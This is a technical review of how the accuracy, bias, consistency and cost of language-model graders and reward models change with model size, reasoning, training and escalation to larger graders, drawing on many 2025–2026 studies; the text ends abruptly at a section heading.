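Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, found both a smooth scaling law and a flat result on human preference. Their method, POLAR, begins with a task that needs no human labels. The model sees answers from different language models and learns to give a higher score to two answers from the same model than to two from different ones. Fine-tuning on human rankings follows. Across five sizes from 50 million to 1 billion parameters, the loss on the first task followed a power law:

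$$L = 0.9\,N^{-0.0425}$$

Doubling the number of parameters *N* cuts this loss by about 3%. But among the larger versions tested on human preferences, the 1.8B and 7B models did about equally well.

The larger preference model was more useful for training. Dou and colleagues used each one to supply rewards for training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which had averaged 47.4% on 20 benchmarks beforehand. Llama reached 52.7% with the smaller preference model and 56.3% with the larger one. When they trained three other models instead, the larger preference model's advantage was between half a point and two points. The preference test evidently did not measure something that matters in training, where a model keeps producing new kinds of answers for the grader to score.

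Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a similar gap in creative writing. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on pairs of stories with Reddit votes, and it agreed with 79% of the votes on new pairs. This suggests that even literary taste is fairly predictable when the training and test labels come from the same source. The model then supplied the labels for graders of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, which reply "A" or "B" instead of giving a score.

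When these smaller graders were used to train a 4-billion-parameter model to write stories, larger graders generally produced better writers, even when the grader was bigger than the writer. The trend was less regular among graders that reasoned before replying. Accuracy on a fixed set of stories did not reliably predict which grader would train the best writer, and some graders became less useful for training as their accuracy rose. The 32B model also judged the finished stories, so these results show how well the smaller graders trained writers to match its preferences, which may differ from readers' preferences.

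## Prompted graders of different sizes within one model family

Most users of LLM graders prompt a general model instead of training one, so they need to know whether a model's 32-billion-parameter version grades better than its 4-billion-parameter version. Comparing different sizes within one model family is the cleanest test, because the models usually share most of their design and training data, and researchers can give them all the same prompt and answers to grade.

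Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, show why comparisons of model size should use models from the same generation. They had Meta's Llama models mark quiz answers and measured agreement with people by Scott's pi, a close relative of Cohen's kappa. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.59 in the Llama 3 release and 0.77 in Llama 3.1. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 0.88, so anyone who compared it with the Llama 3 8B model would have attributed the whole gain to size, when most of it came from the update.

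### Accuracy on pairs of answers

Yang and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters on four datasets. Three contain pairs of answers to compare: LLMBar, where the worse answer often looks better; 1,997 pairs from Chatbot Arena; and 894 pairs without ties from PandaLM's test set. The fourth has 200 technical answers from Judge's Verdict, which graders mark on a three-level scale. The last column of the table gives the study's best grader for each dataset, which always came from a company other than Qwen's developer.

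| Dataset | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | Best grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 46.3% | 67.8% | 90.0% |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.5% | 68.8% | 74.2% |
| PandaLM | 77.9% | 76.9% | 85.7% |
| Judge's Verdict | 59.5% | 53.0% | 68.0% |

Most of the improvement came at the smallest model sizes. Accuracy on LLMBar had already reached 61.7% at 4B parameters, and more than half of the total rise on Arena came between 1.7B and 4B.

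Yang and colleagues compared graders of neighbouring sizes with McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs that exactly one grader judged correctly. They left out pairs where either grader's verdict was unreadable, so that a difference in following the format wouldn't be counted as a difference in judgement. After correction for 18 such tests, only the differences between the 1.7B and 4B graders on LLMBar and Arena remained significant.

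Size may still help beyond 4 billion parameters. Accuracy on LLMBar rose by another 6 points, or about 26 pairs, over the two steps from 4B to 32B. In the earlier example with 400 pairs, a single step needed a gain of 7 points to remain significant after the correction. A direct comparison of 4B with 32B would have had a better chance of reaching significance. If exactly one of the two models was right on 80 pairs, a net gain of 26 means that 32B was right on about 53 of them and 4B on about 27, which is clearly significant at the usual 5% level for a single test.

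The two flat results have different explanations. Yang and colleagues estimated human ceilings by comparing each annotator with the others. On PandaLM, the human kappa was 0.920 and the best grader's was 0.753, so the larger Qwen3 models had plenty of room to improve on the smaller ones but didn't. On Judge's Verdict, the human kappa was only 0.562 and the best grader's was 0.620. Labels that noisy can't separate good graders well, and the apparent decline of 6.5 points is a difference of 13 answers out of 200, with widely overlapping confidence intervals.

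The smallest model may have scored 78% on PandaLM but only 46% on LLMBar because it relied on surface features. Length and fluency probably point to the better answer in most ordinary pairs, but LLMBar includes many pairs where they point to the worse one. This would also explain why a larger model gains little on PandaLM, where those cues already work, but the study didn't test this explanation.

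*JudgeProfile*, which tests a longer series of model sizes, suggests that the gains above 4 billion parameters are real. It measures how often Qwen3.5 models agree with reference labels on 11,765 pairs, enough to bring the standard error below half a percentage point.

| Qwen3.5 model | 0.8B | 4B | 9B | 27B | 122B | 397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 47.9% | 63.8% | 66.7% | 70.8% | 69.0% | 69.1% |

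Accuracy rose by 3 points from the 4B to the 9B model and by 4 from the 9B to the 27B, but rose no further in the two largest models. Those two are mixtures of experts, which use only part of the network for each token, in this case about 10 and 17 billion parameters. Both these parameter counts and the models' scores lie between those of the 9B and 27B models. The plateau may therefore reflect the design of the largest models rather than a limit on the benefits of size.

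Yang and colleagues compared MiniMax M2, M2.1, M2.5 and M2.7 and found that newer releases didn't help much. Accuracy on the pairwise datasets never changed by more than 2.2 points from one release to the next, and none of the nine tests was significant even before correction. This doesn't hold for all updates, since there was a large gain between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 at 8 billion parameters.

### Quiz answers

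Thakur and colleagues chose a task on which people almost always agree. Nine models answered 400 trivia questions, and each grader saw the reference answers and replied "correct" or "incorrect". Three human markers agreed with their majority verdict at a Scott's pi of 0.96, so label noise was unlikely to obscure an improvement in grading.

| Family | Smaller model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.74 (13B) | 0.69 |
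| Llama 3 | 0.59 (8B) | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.77 (8B) | 0.88 |

The larger model did better in the two newer families but worse in Llama 2. To measure leniency, Thakur and colleagues assume that a grader reaches the right verdict with one probability and otherwise replies "correct" with a second probability. These were 0.74 and 0.87 for Llama 2 13B, and 0.66 and 0.99 for Llama 2 70B. The larger model therefore reached the right verdict on its own less often, and otherwise almost always passed the answer. It even passed many dummy answers that consisted only of "Yes" or "Sure".

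In Llama 3.1, both sizes had the same leniency, 0.82. The 70B model agreed better with people because it reached the right verdict independently more often (0.88 against 0.77), so there were fewer cases where leniency could lead to a wrong verdict. With only two sizes in each family, these results can't show whether the improvement was gradual.

### Essays

Scoring essays takes finer judgement than marking a quiz. *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5 models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on 1,199 school essays that humans had also scored. Each model gave each essay an overall score and then, in separate calls, scores from 0 to 10 for traits such as organisation and use of the source text. The table gives quadratic-weighted kappa, averaged over eight writing tasks.

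| How the final score was made | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Average of trait scores | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Average, stretched to fill the scale | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Average, stretched using 30 other essays | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

In the second row, the 3B model looks much worse than the 1.5B model because it graded severely. It gave almost every trait a score between 2 and 4, so its averages fell near the bottom of the scale, where weighted kappa penalised them heavily. Stretching the averages so that the lowest-scoring essay gets the minimum and the highest-scoring one the maximum corrects this and puts the three models in order of size. But this method needs a batch of essays, which a teacher marking a single essay doesn't have. When Nguyen and colleagues fixed the stretching in advance using 30 other essays, the 3B model's lead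 disappeared.

Rank correlation ignores how severely a model grades, so it is a fairer measure of how well the models could tell essays apart. Averaged over the eight traits, the rank correlation between the models' trait scores and human scores rose from 0.25 for the 0.5B model to 0.39 for the 1.5B model, but only to 0.40 for the 3B model.

None of these graders was good enough to assign marks. Two human raters reached a weighted kappa of 0.77, and a baseline that scored essays only by their length reached 0.52. People tend to give longer essays higher marks, but the small models didn't reward length enough. When asked for one overall score, the 1.5B model overrated the shortest quarter of essays by 22% of the scale and underrated the longest quarter by 7%. Large graders have more often rewarded length too much.

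There is less evidence on larger essay graders. In *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B was the only one of four models whose marks for exam essays were both stable and varied enough. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) describes an earlier study in which scale did not reliably predict scoring performance. Neither result includes a comparison across model sizes that could settle whether larger models grade essays better.

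### Bias

Larger and more accurate graders are usually less biased, though how much of this comes from size is uncertain. On LLMBar, Yang and colleagues found that Qwen3 1.7B flipped 32% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places, compared with 12% to 15% for the MiniMax models. Its verbosity bias, measured by adding fixed, harmless padding, was 0.55, compared with about 0.13 for MiniMax. Across all eight Qwen3 and MiniMax graders, accuracy and flip rate correlated at −0.96. But half of these graders are MiniMax models, so the correlation mixes size with differences between companies. The two measures also overlap, since every flip includes a wrong verdict.

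Position bias doesn't explain most of the smallest model's errors. If its accuracy is also 46% when averaged over both answer orders, it chose the better answer in both orders on about 30% of pairs, changed its choice with the order on 32%, and chose the worse answer in both orders on 38%. Correcting for position bias would not fix the errors in that last group.

Norman and colleagues found that position bias differed greatly between two models in one family. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices between the first and second position were 0.2 percentage points away from an even split, while those of the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash were 12.5 points away. Google doesn't publish the sizes of these models, so this is at best indirect evidence about scale.

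Zhou and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 graders at a range of sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, but they had trained these graders to resist bias. Their test, JudgeBiasBench, takes pairs of answers where the better one is known and adds an irrelevant feature that favours the worse one, such as a confident tone, an invented authority or a claim that most people prefer it. The bias sensitivity rate is the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the change. Accuracy rose with size both for graders that write out a verdict and for preference models, with or without the added feature. Bias sensitivity fell noticeably with size for the graders that write out a verdict, but for preference models it was low at every size and hardly changed.

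The flat line for preference models probably reflects their training more than their size. At 7 billion parameters, the anti-bias training cut sensitivity from 30.4% to 12.2% for a preference model and from 20.7% to 10.8% for the grader that writes a verdict. If the training works about equally well on preference models of every size, it leaves little room for larger ones to do better. Preference models without this training can still benefit from size, as the Skywork models did on pairs where style favoured the wrong answer.

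Some of the decline among the graders that write a verdict may come from accuracy alone. For example, an unbiased grader might know the answer to some pairs and guess on the rest, then guess again whenever the text changes.

| | Weaker grader | Stronger grader |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs it knows, out of 100 | 20 | 60 |
| Lucky guesses | 40 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 80% |
| Correct verdicts lost after a harmless change | 20 | 10 |
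| Apparent bias sensitivity | 33% | 12.5% |

When biasing features were added on JudgeBiasBench, the 7B Qwen2.5 without anti-bias training changed 886 correct verdicts to wrong ones, but it also changed 416 wrong verdicts to correct ones. The 416 changes give an estimate of how many of the 886 were due to chance, so the difference of 470 is better evidence of bias than the full 886. Reporting this difference for every model size would show whether larger graders resist the added features better or just guess less often.

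### Stability when the wording changes

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested whether graders give the same verdict when an instruction is reworded without changing its meaning. For example, one prompt has graders judge whether a statement is "factually correct", and another whether it is "accurate". Graders also rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, picked the more relevant of two passages and picked the better of two answers. They saw each prompt twice, so the effect of wording could be separated from inconsistency on identical prompts. The table gives the results for Qwen3 8B, 14B and 32B, in that order.

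| Task | Agreement across two wordings | Agreement on a repeated prompt | Cost of rewording (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 85%, 89%, 95% | 91%, 93%, over 99% | 6.0, 4.2, 4.4 |
| Coherence | 56%, 58%, 70% | 73%, 78%, 98% | 16.8, 20.4, 27.2 |
| Relevance | 87%, 93%, 95% | 91%, 96%, 99% | 3.2, 0.4, 3.6 |
| Preference | 77%, 87%, 95% | 83%, 91%, over 99% | 6.5, 5.0, 2.7 |

The last column is roughly the second minus the first, though for relevance and preference it uses only one order of the candidates. It shows no consistent gain from model size, and Bellibatlu and colleagues conclude that parameter count did not predict stability in this family.

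That conclusion is correct for their measure but could mislead someone choosing a grader. Agreement across wordings improved with each increase in model size on every task, so the 32B model gave the most stable verdicts. Its drop in agreement after rewording looks large on coherence partly because it was so consistent when the same prompt was repeated. The 8B model already gave conflicting verdicts on 27% of repeated prompts, so its agreement had less room to fall.

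Bellibatlu and colleagues recognise this problem and decline to interpret any result where agreement on repeated prompts is below 90%. That excludes the results for the 8B and 14B models on coherence and for the 8B model on preference. In the remaining results, the three models are too close to separate on factuality, the 14B model did best on relevance, and the 32B model did better than the 14B model on preference. This is too little evidence to establish that wording sensitivity is unrelated to size.

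### Voting among repeated runs

A small grader is cheap enough to run several times, but taking the majority verdict works well only if the runs make different mistakes. Yang and colleagues measured how much the mistakes overlap using the error correlation, *ρ*, which is 0 if the runs err independently and 1 if they are always right or wrong on the same pairs.

Their model gives each pair its own probability *q* that a run will judge it correctly, and assumes that *q* varies across pairs according to a beta distribution. If the average accuracy is *p*, the distribution has the parameters

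$$\alpha = p\left(\frac{1}{\rho}-1\right), \qquad \beta = (1-p)\left(\frac{1}{\rho}-1\right)$$

When *ρ* is high, nearly every *q* is close to 0 or 1, so another run repeats the verdict. For a grader with 70% accuracy, the formula gives the following results for a vote of three runs.

| Error correlation | Accuracy of three votes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4% |
| 0.70 | 70.4% |
| 0.95 | 70.0% |

On LLMBar, the Qwen3 graders had error correlations between 0.94 and 0.97, even though Yang and colleagues had made the outputs more random for this experiment. The MiniMax graders' correlations were between 0.66 and 0.71. The model predicted jury accuracy on LLMBar with a median error of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 7.8 points when the team assumed independent errors.

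Qwen3 1.7B scored 46.3% alone, 47.5% with three votes and 48.2% with five, a total gain of about eight pairs. If its errors had been independent, five votes would have lowered its score to about 43%, because majority voting reduces the accuracy of a grader that is wrong more than half the time. Juries of different models did worse than they would have with independent errors, so mixing families didn't remove the shared errors.

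Debate produced much larger changes. When Qwen3 4B exchanged arguments with the stronger GLM-5.1, its accuracy rose by 24 points from the first round to the final verdict, reaching 89.7%. But GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% on its own, so debate offered no advantage over using the stronger model alone. Yang and colleagues warn that their program recorded unreadable first-round verdicts as "A" and didn't save the original replies. Some of the apparent persuasion may therefore have been the small model recovering from a formatting error.

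### Whether small graders fail at judging or at format

The smallest models more often fail to give a readable verdict, which makes a grader useless in an automatic system even if it judges well. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), the smallest of seven graders gave unreadable output in 23% of its ratings and accounted for more than half of all failures. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) reports that models with at least 1.5 billion parameters reliably put their verdicts in brackets when asked. Large models can still have formatting problems, however, as Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did with the simple structured output requested in the same study.

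How a study counts unreadable verdicts can change the shape of its scaling curve. Suppose a small grader is right on 70% of its readable verdicts, and 23% of its output is unreadable. Its accuracy is 70% if the researchers leave out the unreadable output, as Yang and colleagues do, but 54% if they count it as wrong, as *JudgeProfile* does. *SLMJury* (2026) also gives no credit for unreadable output, though its program first tries six ways of finding a verdict. A larger grader with the same judgement and perfect formatting would score the same under the first rule and 16 points higher under the second.

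In an extreme case from *Aletheia* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter grader trained to compare computer programs often generated output without stopping, and it gave a readable verdict only 43% of the time. Its rank correlation still looked high because the measure counted each failure as a tie.

The weakest results within these model families came from poor judging rather than formatting errors. Nguyen and colleagues had only one unreadable reply in 21,584 calls, so their 0.5B model followed the format almost perfectly but judged essays badly. Qwen3 1.7B's 46% on LLMBar came from readable verdicts alone.

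The instability of Qwen3 8B in *JudgeSense* came from both unreadable replies and changed judgments, depending on the task. When it chose between two answers, 11% of its replies were unreadable, which *JudgeSense* counts as disagreements. Each comparison between prompt wordings involves two replies, so formatting could account for anywhere from about half to nearly all of the disagreements on this task. When it rated coherence, less than 1% of its replies were unreadable, yet its rating changed with the wording on 44% of the items.

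### Which curves look sudden

The rise between about 1 and 4 billion parameters is the best candidate for a sudden improvement. Qwen3's score on LLMBar rose from chance level to 62% with 2.4 times as many parameters, and Qwen3.5's rose from 48% at 0.8 billion parameters to 64% at 4 billion. Both scores then rose much more slowly.

Neither curve shows the flat stretch at smaller sizes that would suggest an emergent ability. Yang and colleagues tested nothing below 1.7 billion parameters. The 0.8B Qwen3.5 model may have lost accuracy because some of its verdicts were unreadable, as well as because some were wrong. Qwen3 1.7B scored at chance on LLMBar but far above chance on PandaLM and Arena, so at most it lacked the skill of rejecting wrong answers that look good. On essays, even the 0.5B model had some skill when it scored traits separately, and the next larger model had more.

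None of these studies reports the probabilities behind the verdicts at each size, so we can't tell whether Qwen3's preference for the better answer on LLMBar appeared between 1.7B and 4B or was already growing at smaller sizes but was too weak to change the verdict.

### What a ladder still mixes with size

The models in a family may differ in how they were trained. Developers often train small models on the output of larger ones, a method called distillation. If only the small graders in a family were distilled from a larger one, comparing the family's scores will understate how much size matters for models trained on the same text. Distillation will also make the small graders' mistakes more like the large one's. It doesn't remove the effect of size altogether. In *JudgeProfile*, three models that DeepSeek distilled from its much larger R1 scored 58.7% at 7 billion parameters, 64.5% at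 14 billion and 65.3% at 32 billion.

The choice of prompt also affects the comparison, even when every size gets the same one. When Thakur and colleagues replaced a short prompt with detailed marking guidelines, their best graders agreed slightly better with people, and the others agreed less. A study with long instructions would therefore find a larger improvement with model size than one with short instructions.

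The software that runs a model can matter as much as its size. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 both directly and through an agent program that sent it items in batches of fifty. On repeated coherence prompts, its self-agreement was 99.8% in the direct test and 68.4% through the program. That gap is larger than the one between the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3. Researchers who run the small and large models of a family with different software could therefore easily mistake the effect of the software for an effect of scale.

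## Training and reasoning time as substitutes for size

Comparisons within a model family vary the grader's size but not how it answers. Other experiments keep the size fixed and vary how long the grader reasons or what its developers train it on. These changes can improve grading as much as switching to a model more than twice as large.

### Reasoning before the verdict

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3 models on RewardBench with reasoning mode off and on, showing each pair of responses in both orders. Each cell gives accuracy without reasoning, then with it.

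| RewardBench category | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 64% → 83% | 86% → 93% | 95% → 96% |
| Chat Hard | 45% → 47% | 47% → 60% | 60% → 79% |
| Safety | 48% → 48% | 72% → 72% | 84% → 88% |
| Reasoning | 52% → 70% | 66% → 87% | 77% → 96% |
| Average | 52% → 62% | 68% → 78% | 79% → 90% |

Reasoning raised the average by about 10 points at every size. With it, the 1.7B model nearly matched the 4B model without it. The smaller model probably also used less computation, since reasoning multiplied its computation by about 1.8 and the 4B model has about 2.4 times as many parameters.

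At 4 billion parameters, reasoning added 10.5 points and took 1.82 times the computation. Putting seven labelled examples in the prompt instead added 4.5 points. It took 8.16 times the computation because the grader had to read all seven again with every pair. Counting operations understates the delay that reasoning adds, because a model reads its prompt in parallel but writes one token at a time.

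Jayarao and colleagues conclude that reliable judging requires a minimum level of model capacity, because the 0.6B model stayed below 50% on Chat Hard and Safety even with reasoning. But in their results, the minimum varies with the task and with whether the model uses reasoning or is given examples. The smallest model to beat guessing on Chat Hard had 4 billion parameters without reasoning and 1.7 billion with it. Reasoning also raised the 0.6B model from about chance to 70% on the reasoning category. Seven examples raised its Safety score to 58%, but barely helped on Chat Hard and didn't help on the reasoning category.

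Some kinds of help seem to work only if the model is capable enough. On Safety, a written rubric raised the 1.7B model's score from 72% to 84%, level with the unaided 4B model, but lowered the 0.6B model's score by about 4 points.

### When more reasoning helps

Vaugrante and Hagendorff found no benefit from extra reasoning. When their ten models checked answers against a key, accuracy differed by an average of only 0.1 percentage points between low and medium (default) reasoning effort. Most items needed little reasoning, since all 60 combinations of model, prompt and effort agreed on 429 of the 600. On the 47 items with the most disagreement, changing the effort changed 13.5% of the verdicts but moved accuracy by only 0.3 points. Every grader did some reasoning, so the experiment can't show how graders perform without it.

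Reasoning should matter most when the grader has to work out the verdict instead of finding it directly in the text. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Jev, a "decision model" from TypeSafe that takes a question with a fixed set of answers and returns a probability for each, without writing anything. Jev came within about two points of GPT-6 on chat quality, safety and checking facts against supplied evidence. On logic puzzles, Jev scored 68.4% and GPT-6 scored 95.9%. Both were almost perfect on pairs of programs with visible bugs, but Jev fell 21 points behind on programming problems where the grader had to trace what the code does.

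Jev and GPT-6 differ in much more than reasoning, so comparisons within one model are better evidence. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters with and without reasoning on three benchmarks. Reasoning helped most in mathematics and coding. It helped little on safety and knowledge, and sometimes made the verdicts worse. In the failures they examined, reasoning had led the grader to weigh irrelevant considerations. The weak result on knowledge makes sense, because reasoning can't supply a fact the model never stored.

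Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, measured how far reasoning can replace size on JudgeBench.

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 65.6% | 84.0% |
| GPT-5.6 | 84.4% | 93.1% |

The 4-billion-parameter model with reasoning matched GPT-5.6 without reasoning. But GPT-5.6 led by 19 points when neither model reasoned and by 9 when both did, so Subramanian's conclusion that a small decision model's weakness on such questions is "a reasoning gap rather than a size gap" is only partly right for graders in general. OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-5.6's size, and the 4B model might have done better with a higher token limit, since its reasoning reached the 4,000-token limit on 63% of the pairs.

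The small model also took a median of 117 seconds per verdict on a laptop, about 170 times as long as a decision model of the same size. That is too slow for many of the uses that make small graders attractive.

Strong graders may depend less on writing out their reasoning. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that removing the written explanation made weaker graders much less consistent on hard items, while some of the best graders stayed as consistent as before.

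### Averaging repeated scores

Another way to use more computation is to score each answer several times. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) tested this on RewardBench 2, where the grader must find the best of four answers. They used three versions of GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off, and took price as a rough guide to size.

| GPT-5.4 version | One score per answer | Average of eight scores |
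|---|---|---|
| Nano | 52.3% | 71.4% |
| Mini | 64.8% | 79.2% |
| Full | 71.7% | 81.5% |

The gap between the cheapest and the most expensive version fell from 19 points to 10. Adding one sentence of criteria to the prompt raised the mini version's average to 81.5%, the same as the full version's, at about a quarter of the cost.

Much of this gain may come from breaking ties. The graders gave whole-number scores from 1 to 10, and Lail and Markham counted any tie for first place as an error. Averaging cut the full version's ties from 20.4% of the questions to 4.5%. If each tie that averaging removed was between the right answer and one other, breaking those ties at random would have added about 8 of the 9.8 points. This could also explain why averaging helped so much more here than majority voting did for the Qwen3 graders on LLMBar, where each run gave a verdict rather than a score.

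### What training adds at a fixed size

Subramanian also studied Kev, a family of open decision models built on Qwen3.5 base models. He tested three sizes, all trained on classification tasks, policy records, consumer complaints and material from software development. The training data included no human preferences between answers, so judging was a new task for these models. The table also includes the 4B base model without this training. All accuracies come from asking the grader to pick the best answer.

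| | Kev-0.8B | 4B base model | Kev-4B | Kev-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 54.0% | 60.9% | 66.6% | 69.1% |
| LLMBar | 48.4% | 49.9% | 71.8% | 74.7% |
| RewardBench 2 (guessing: 25%) | 32.7% | 60.7% | 57.3% | 58.0% |
| Position flip rate on JudgeBench | 68.0% | 40.0% | 38.6% | 38.3% |
| Calibration error | 0.144 | 0.204 | 0.058 | 0.098 |

On LLMBar, training raised the 4B model's score by 21.9 points, while going from 4B to 9B added 2.9. Across all three benchmarks, the 9B model scored 0 to 3 points higher than the 4B model, whether it picked an answer or filled in a checklist for each answer. These differences are within sampling error on 300 to 419 items, but all six favoured the 9B model, so there is probably a small benefit. The larger model was no less sensitive to the order of the answers.

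Much of the 21.9-point gain may be skill at answering in the required form, as with practice on multiple-choice questions, rather than an ability to judge learned from complaints and policy records. The base model did slightly better than Kev-4B on RewardBench 2, so it could already recognise good answers. Subramanian suggests that training mainly made the model's probabilities usable. The ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 4B, which had a different kind of training, achieved most of the same improvement, scoring 67.3% on LLMBar without reasoning.

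Even the smallest Kev had some grading ability that didn't show when it chose between two answers. It scored at chance on LLMBar that way, but 60% with the checklist. A larger model, Claude Haiku 5.5, wrote some of the checklist questions, so part of the improvement is due to Haiku.

Calibration error is the average gap between a grader's stated confidence and how often it is right. It fell from 0.204 to 0.058 with training, but was 0.098 in the 9B model. The comparison is weakened because the figure for Kev-4B comes from 4,864 verdicts on a wider set of benchmarks, while the others come from 1,538.

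Training method can outweigh a large difference in size. Three of the decision models in the study have 27 billion parameters. When they chose between answers on LLMBar, DReX-Max scored 88.3%, pplx-decider 87.1% and Clef 64.0%, which is below the 75.2% of the 4.5-billion-parameter pplx-flash. Consistency also varies with training among models of the same size. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had an inconsistency score of 0.530, while fine-tuned graders of that size scored 0.245 (M-Prometheus) and 0.515 (JudgeLRM).

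### Sending uncertain cases to a larger grader

A small grader doesn't have to be as good as a large one if it can identify which cases to pass to the large one. Huang and colleagues had halved the cost of using GPT-4 this way. Li and colleagues had Jev judge each pair in both orders and accepted its verdict if its probability, averaged over the two orders, was at least 0.9. Otherwise, GPT-6 judged the pair without seeing Jev's answer. They chose this threshold using 96 pairs, then tested it on others.

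| Test pairs | Sent to GPT-6 | Jev alone | Combination | GPT-6 alone | Share of GPT-6's fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 25% | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 65% | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 67% |
| All (1,610) | 31% | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 41% |

The combination can beat GPT-6 because the two graders make different mistakes. It saves much less on JudgeBench, where Jev is unsure more often.

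The method fails when the small grader is confident and wrong. On RM-Bench, 1.5% of Jev's confident verdicts were wrong when the better answer was more elaborate, but 7.9% were wrong when the worse answer was more elaborate. Sending a pair on to GPT-6 also doesn't help when GPT-6 makes the same error, as it did for 15 of Jev's 75 errors on JudgeBench.

Escalation works best when the small grader is already good. Subramanian used Claude Opus 5.5 as the larger grader, which scored 91.7% alone on his LLMBar test pairs. When Kev-4B graded first, the combination scored 91.0% but escalated 80% of the pairs to Opus. When the 27-billion-parameter pplx-decider graded first, the combination scored 91.7% and escalated only 17%. On JudgeBench, Kev-4B escalated 67% of the pairs, for a combined score of 89.5%. Escalating the same share at random would have given 84.9%, so Kev-4B's confidence helped only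 modestly in finding its errors.

The choice of uncertainty signal also matters. Lail and Markham used the variation between a small grader's repeated scores as the signal, but it separated right from wrong verdicts with an AUC of only 0.60, and they advise against relying on it. Jev's confidence had an AUC of 0.73 on JudgeBench and 0.88 on RewardBench.

A threshold that works on one set of questions may not work on another. Subramanian's threshold for Kev-4B sent only 16% of the RewardBench 2 questions to Opus, and the combination scored 17 points below Opus alone. Li and colleagues recommend labelling about 100 pairs from each new kind of work and choosing a threshold that looks safe even after allowing for sampling error. This method matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly on two new sets of pairs, but it sent 74% of the pairs to GPT-6 and saved only a quarter of the fee.

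### Using fine-tuning to forecast a threshold

If training can lift a grader off chance level without making it larger, a size threshold means little unless it comes with the amount of training. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, turned this problem into a forecasting method. They measured scale by pre-training loss and, like Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, modelled performance as flat up to a point of emergence, *E*, and then rising in a straight line. When they fine-tuned models on a task, *E* moved to a higher loss, which means that weaker models could do the task. More fine-tuning examples moved it further. With *D* examples, the point of emergence followed

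$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

where *k*, *α* and *C* are fitted constants. To predict when a model will manage the task from a prompt alone, they set *D* to the number of examples in the prompt.

To apply this to a grader, a developer could fine-tune copies of checkpoints that all judge at chance, using different numbers of labelled pairs. In an invented example, better-than-chance judging first appears at a loss of 2.2 with 10,000 pairs, 2.1 with 1,000 and 2.0 with 100. Each tenfold cut in the number of pairs lowers the threshold by 0.1, so a prompted grader with ten examples should start to beat chance at a loss of about 1.9. The developer can then use a scaling law for loss to convert that figure into a model size.

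Snell and colleagues fitted their formula to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked its predictions with models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. They could predict emergence on MMLU using models trained with 4.3 times less computation than the first model to show the ability. The factor was 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA (a test of grammatical judgement) and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA. With a fixed amount of training text, four times the computation trains a model with four times the parameters, which is about one or two sizes larger in a typical model family.

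None of these tasks involves grading answers. In grading, a small checkpoint may learn from the labelled pairs to favour superficial features, as the fine-tuned graders that Huang and colleagues tested apparently had. It would then score above chance on ordinary pairs without being able to judge the answers, and the forecast would put the threshold too early. Testing the checkpoints on pairs where the worse answer looks better, as in LLMBar, would reduce this risk.

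The method also needs checkpoints with comparable losses, which few outsiders have for commercial models. Snell and colleagues warn that it may not carry over to distilled models, and many small graders may be distilled. They also don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up the learning of a new ability or brings out one the model already has. Kev-4B's base model suggests that fine-tuning can sometimes bring out an existing ability.

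## Grading answers from models as capable as the grader

Most of the comparisons so far kept the answers fixed and changed the grader. In practice, people use the newest graders on the newest models, so the answers improve too. In this invented example, the grader and the answers both get better every year.

| Share of wrong answers caught | 2024 model's answers | 2025 model's answers | 2026 model's answers |
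|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 grader | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| 2025 grader | 75% | 60% | 40% |
| 2026 grader | 90% | 75% | 60% |

On a test built in 2024, which contains only the 2024 model's answers, successive graders improve from catching 60% of the mistakes to catching 90%. But each year's grader catches only 60% of the mistakes in that year's answers. Users still benefit because newer models make fewer mistakes.

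### Why better answers are harder to grade

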